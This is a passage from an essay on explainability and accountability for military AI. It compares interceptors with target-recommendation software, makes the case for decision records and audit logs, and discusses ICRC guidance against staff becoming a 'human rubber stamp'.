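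*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) defends people's self-knowledge, arguing that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. On this view, a soldier might be wrong about what made a figure look hostile but right that he had considered calling for orders before he fired. The second kind of report resembles the list of options in a decision record.

If human explanations are this unreliable, it would be unreasonable to ban a machine merely because its explanations are imperfect. But a court can question a soldier, compare the answers with other testimony and punish a crime, which gives other soldiers a reason to take care. Punishing software would achieve nothing, so the law has to apply to the people who built, approved or used it. To judge them fairly, a court needs evidence of what each of them did.

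When investigators review a decision, machines have one advantage over soldiers. Engineers can run a machine's decision again with one detail changed, but only if the system saved the right data.

People are also less likely than copies of the same software to all make the same mistake. Suppose an unfamiliar type of ambulance arrives at each of an army's 100 checkpoints. If a guard at each checkpoint independently has a 1 percent chance of mistaking it for a military vehicle, the expected number of mistakes is one, and the chance of ten or more is below 1 in 10 million. If identical software replaces the guards and has a 1 percent chance of misclassifying that type of ambulance, the expected number is still one, but there is a 1 percent chance that it makes the mistake at all 100 checkpoints.

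Real guards aren't fully independent, because they share training, orders and rumours. Identical software is also easier to repair, since one correction fixes every copy. But engineers can't make that correction until someone finds the cause, and by then the systems at all 100 checkpoints may have fired.

### What armed forces owe before, during and after use

The four-step argument treats explanation as a single requirement, but different people need different things at different times.

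Before use, commanders and the officials who approve a system need evidence that it is reliable and a clear statement of its limits. Thorough enough testing can provide both, even for an opaque system. During use, the operator needs enough information to intervene and a way to do so. The operator sometimes needs the system's reasons, but in other cases a status light and a stop button are better.

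After an autonomous system causes harm, investigators, courts and victims need a record of what it did. *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021), a study for the US Navy, collects 565 questions about the risks of autonomous systems and sorts them into 13 categories, with no separate category for explainability. One category is "operational audit logs", which record a system's inputs, actions, interactions and outcomes for later analysis and legal accountability. Another is the requirement that a person be legally accountable for the system at all times.

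A system can meet the first two requirements and fail the third. Suppose a sentry gun uses a single neural network that turns camera images directly into "fire" or "hold". It completes 30,000 varied and realistic trials without a wrongful shot, which puts its rate of wrongful shots below about 1 in 10,000 with 95 percent confidence. According to its manual, nobody has tested it in snow, and an operator can switch it off. One clear evening it shoots a farmer carrying a rake.

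If the gun recorded only the time of the shot, investigators can't tell whether the lens was dirty, the network mistook the rake for a rifle, or someone had chosen the wrong setting. So they can't say whether the commander, the operator or the supplier was at fault, or whether the army should withdraw its other guns. The test results don't help, because a gun with a failure rate just under 1 in 10,000 could still fire several wrongful shots in 50,000 decisions.

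If the gun had also saved its images, its weights and the operator's settings, investigators could remove the rake from the image and run the decision again. The network would be just as opaque, but they would have a good chance of finding the cause. A gun with simple, readable rules would also fail the third requirement if it saved nothing, so the army should insist on a record whatever kind of software it buys.

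### An interceptor and a target list

Two military systems show how much the requirements vary. One is an interceptor that protects a ship from missiles. The other is a program that recommends targets to headquarters staff, who have hours to decide.

| | Interceptor | Target recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Tests with missiles, decoys and airliners; stated limits | Tests in realistic settings with civilians, using the staff who will work with it |
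| During use | Clear status; a way to stop firing | Evidence for each target, with its source and date; time to challenge it |
| After harm | Tracks, classifications, shots, commands and software version | The program's data, and what the staff saw, checked and decided |

A missile that flies at 700 metres per second and appears 7 kilometres away will arrive in 10 seconds. An operator who stopped to read an explanation might use up most of that time, so Wood's objection holds here. The commander has to make the legal judgement earlier, when deciding whether to switch the interceptor on, in what area and for how long.

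Current practice makes this judgement easier because, according to the ICRC, armed forces typically use such weapons against missiles and other clearly military objects, mostly where no civilians are present, and nearly always with a supervisor who can intervene. Wood notes that many of these weapons also engage fast aircraft, which may have people aboard. After the *Vincennes*, no navy should accept an interceptor without evidence of how it responds to airliners. An opaque interceptor could be acceptable with that evidence, fixed software and a full record. One that learned during a battle would not be acceptable, because it would no longer be the weapon that was tested.

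The staff choosing targets can't depend on the program's overall reliability in the same way. If 90 of every 100 buildings it recommends are lawful targets, they still don't know whether the building they are considering is one of the other 10. They have to judge each building separately, and they have time to ask for reasons.

In its April 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, the ICRC accepts that careful use of such programs could reduce harm to civilians, and it doesn't ask states to ban them. It recommends interfaces that show how inputs led to an output, how much weight the program gave to each set of data, and how current the data are. It says staff should never treat the output as the sole basis for a legal judgement. It also says armies should retest a program after changes that affect how it works, review its use afterwards, and suspend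 it when they find a serious fault.

Suppose a program recommends a warehouse as a target, with a score of 0.87. Staff cannot check the recommendation from the score alone. If the program also shows that the score is based on photographs of lorries there at night nine days ago, an officer can ask for newer pictures and may find that the lorries belong to a bakery. The officer can make this check even though the explanation does not describe the network's inner workings.

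Hensoldt and Fraunhofer IOSB's *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) describes a similar case at sea. Software can't classify a boat as military or civilian, and a heat map shows that a harpoon on board raised the boat's military score, which lets a person see that it is a fishing boat. The case is an illustration rather than a trial, and Hensoldt makes military sensors. The heat map would also have to pass the checks that some saliency maps fail.

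An opaque program could still suggest where to look if the staff then built the case for each target from other evidence. That takes time, and the more targets the program produces, the less time the staff have for each. Four officers working for six hours have 24 hours in total, which allows 72 minutes for each of 20 targets but only 3 minutes for each of 480. The ICRC warns that people may become a "human rubber stamp", and recommends that armies deliberately slow down at some points. If armies won't do this, the staff may have only a few minutes to judge each target, and much less assurance than the interceptor's operator that no civilians are there.
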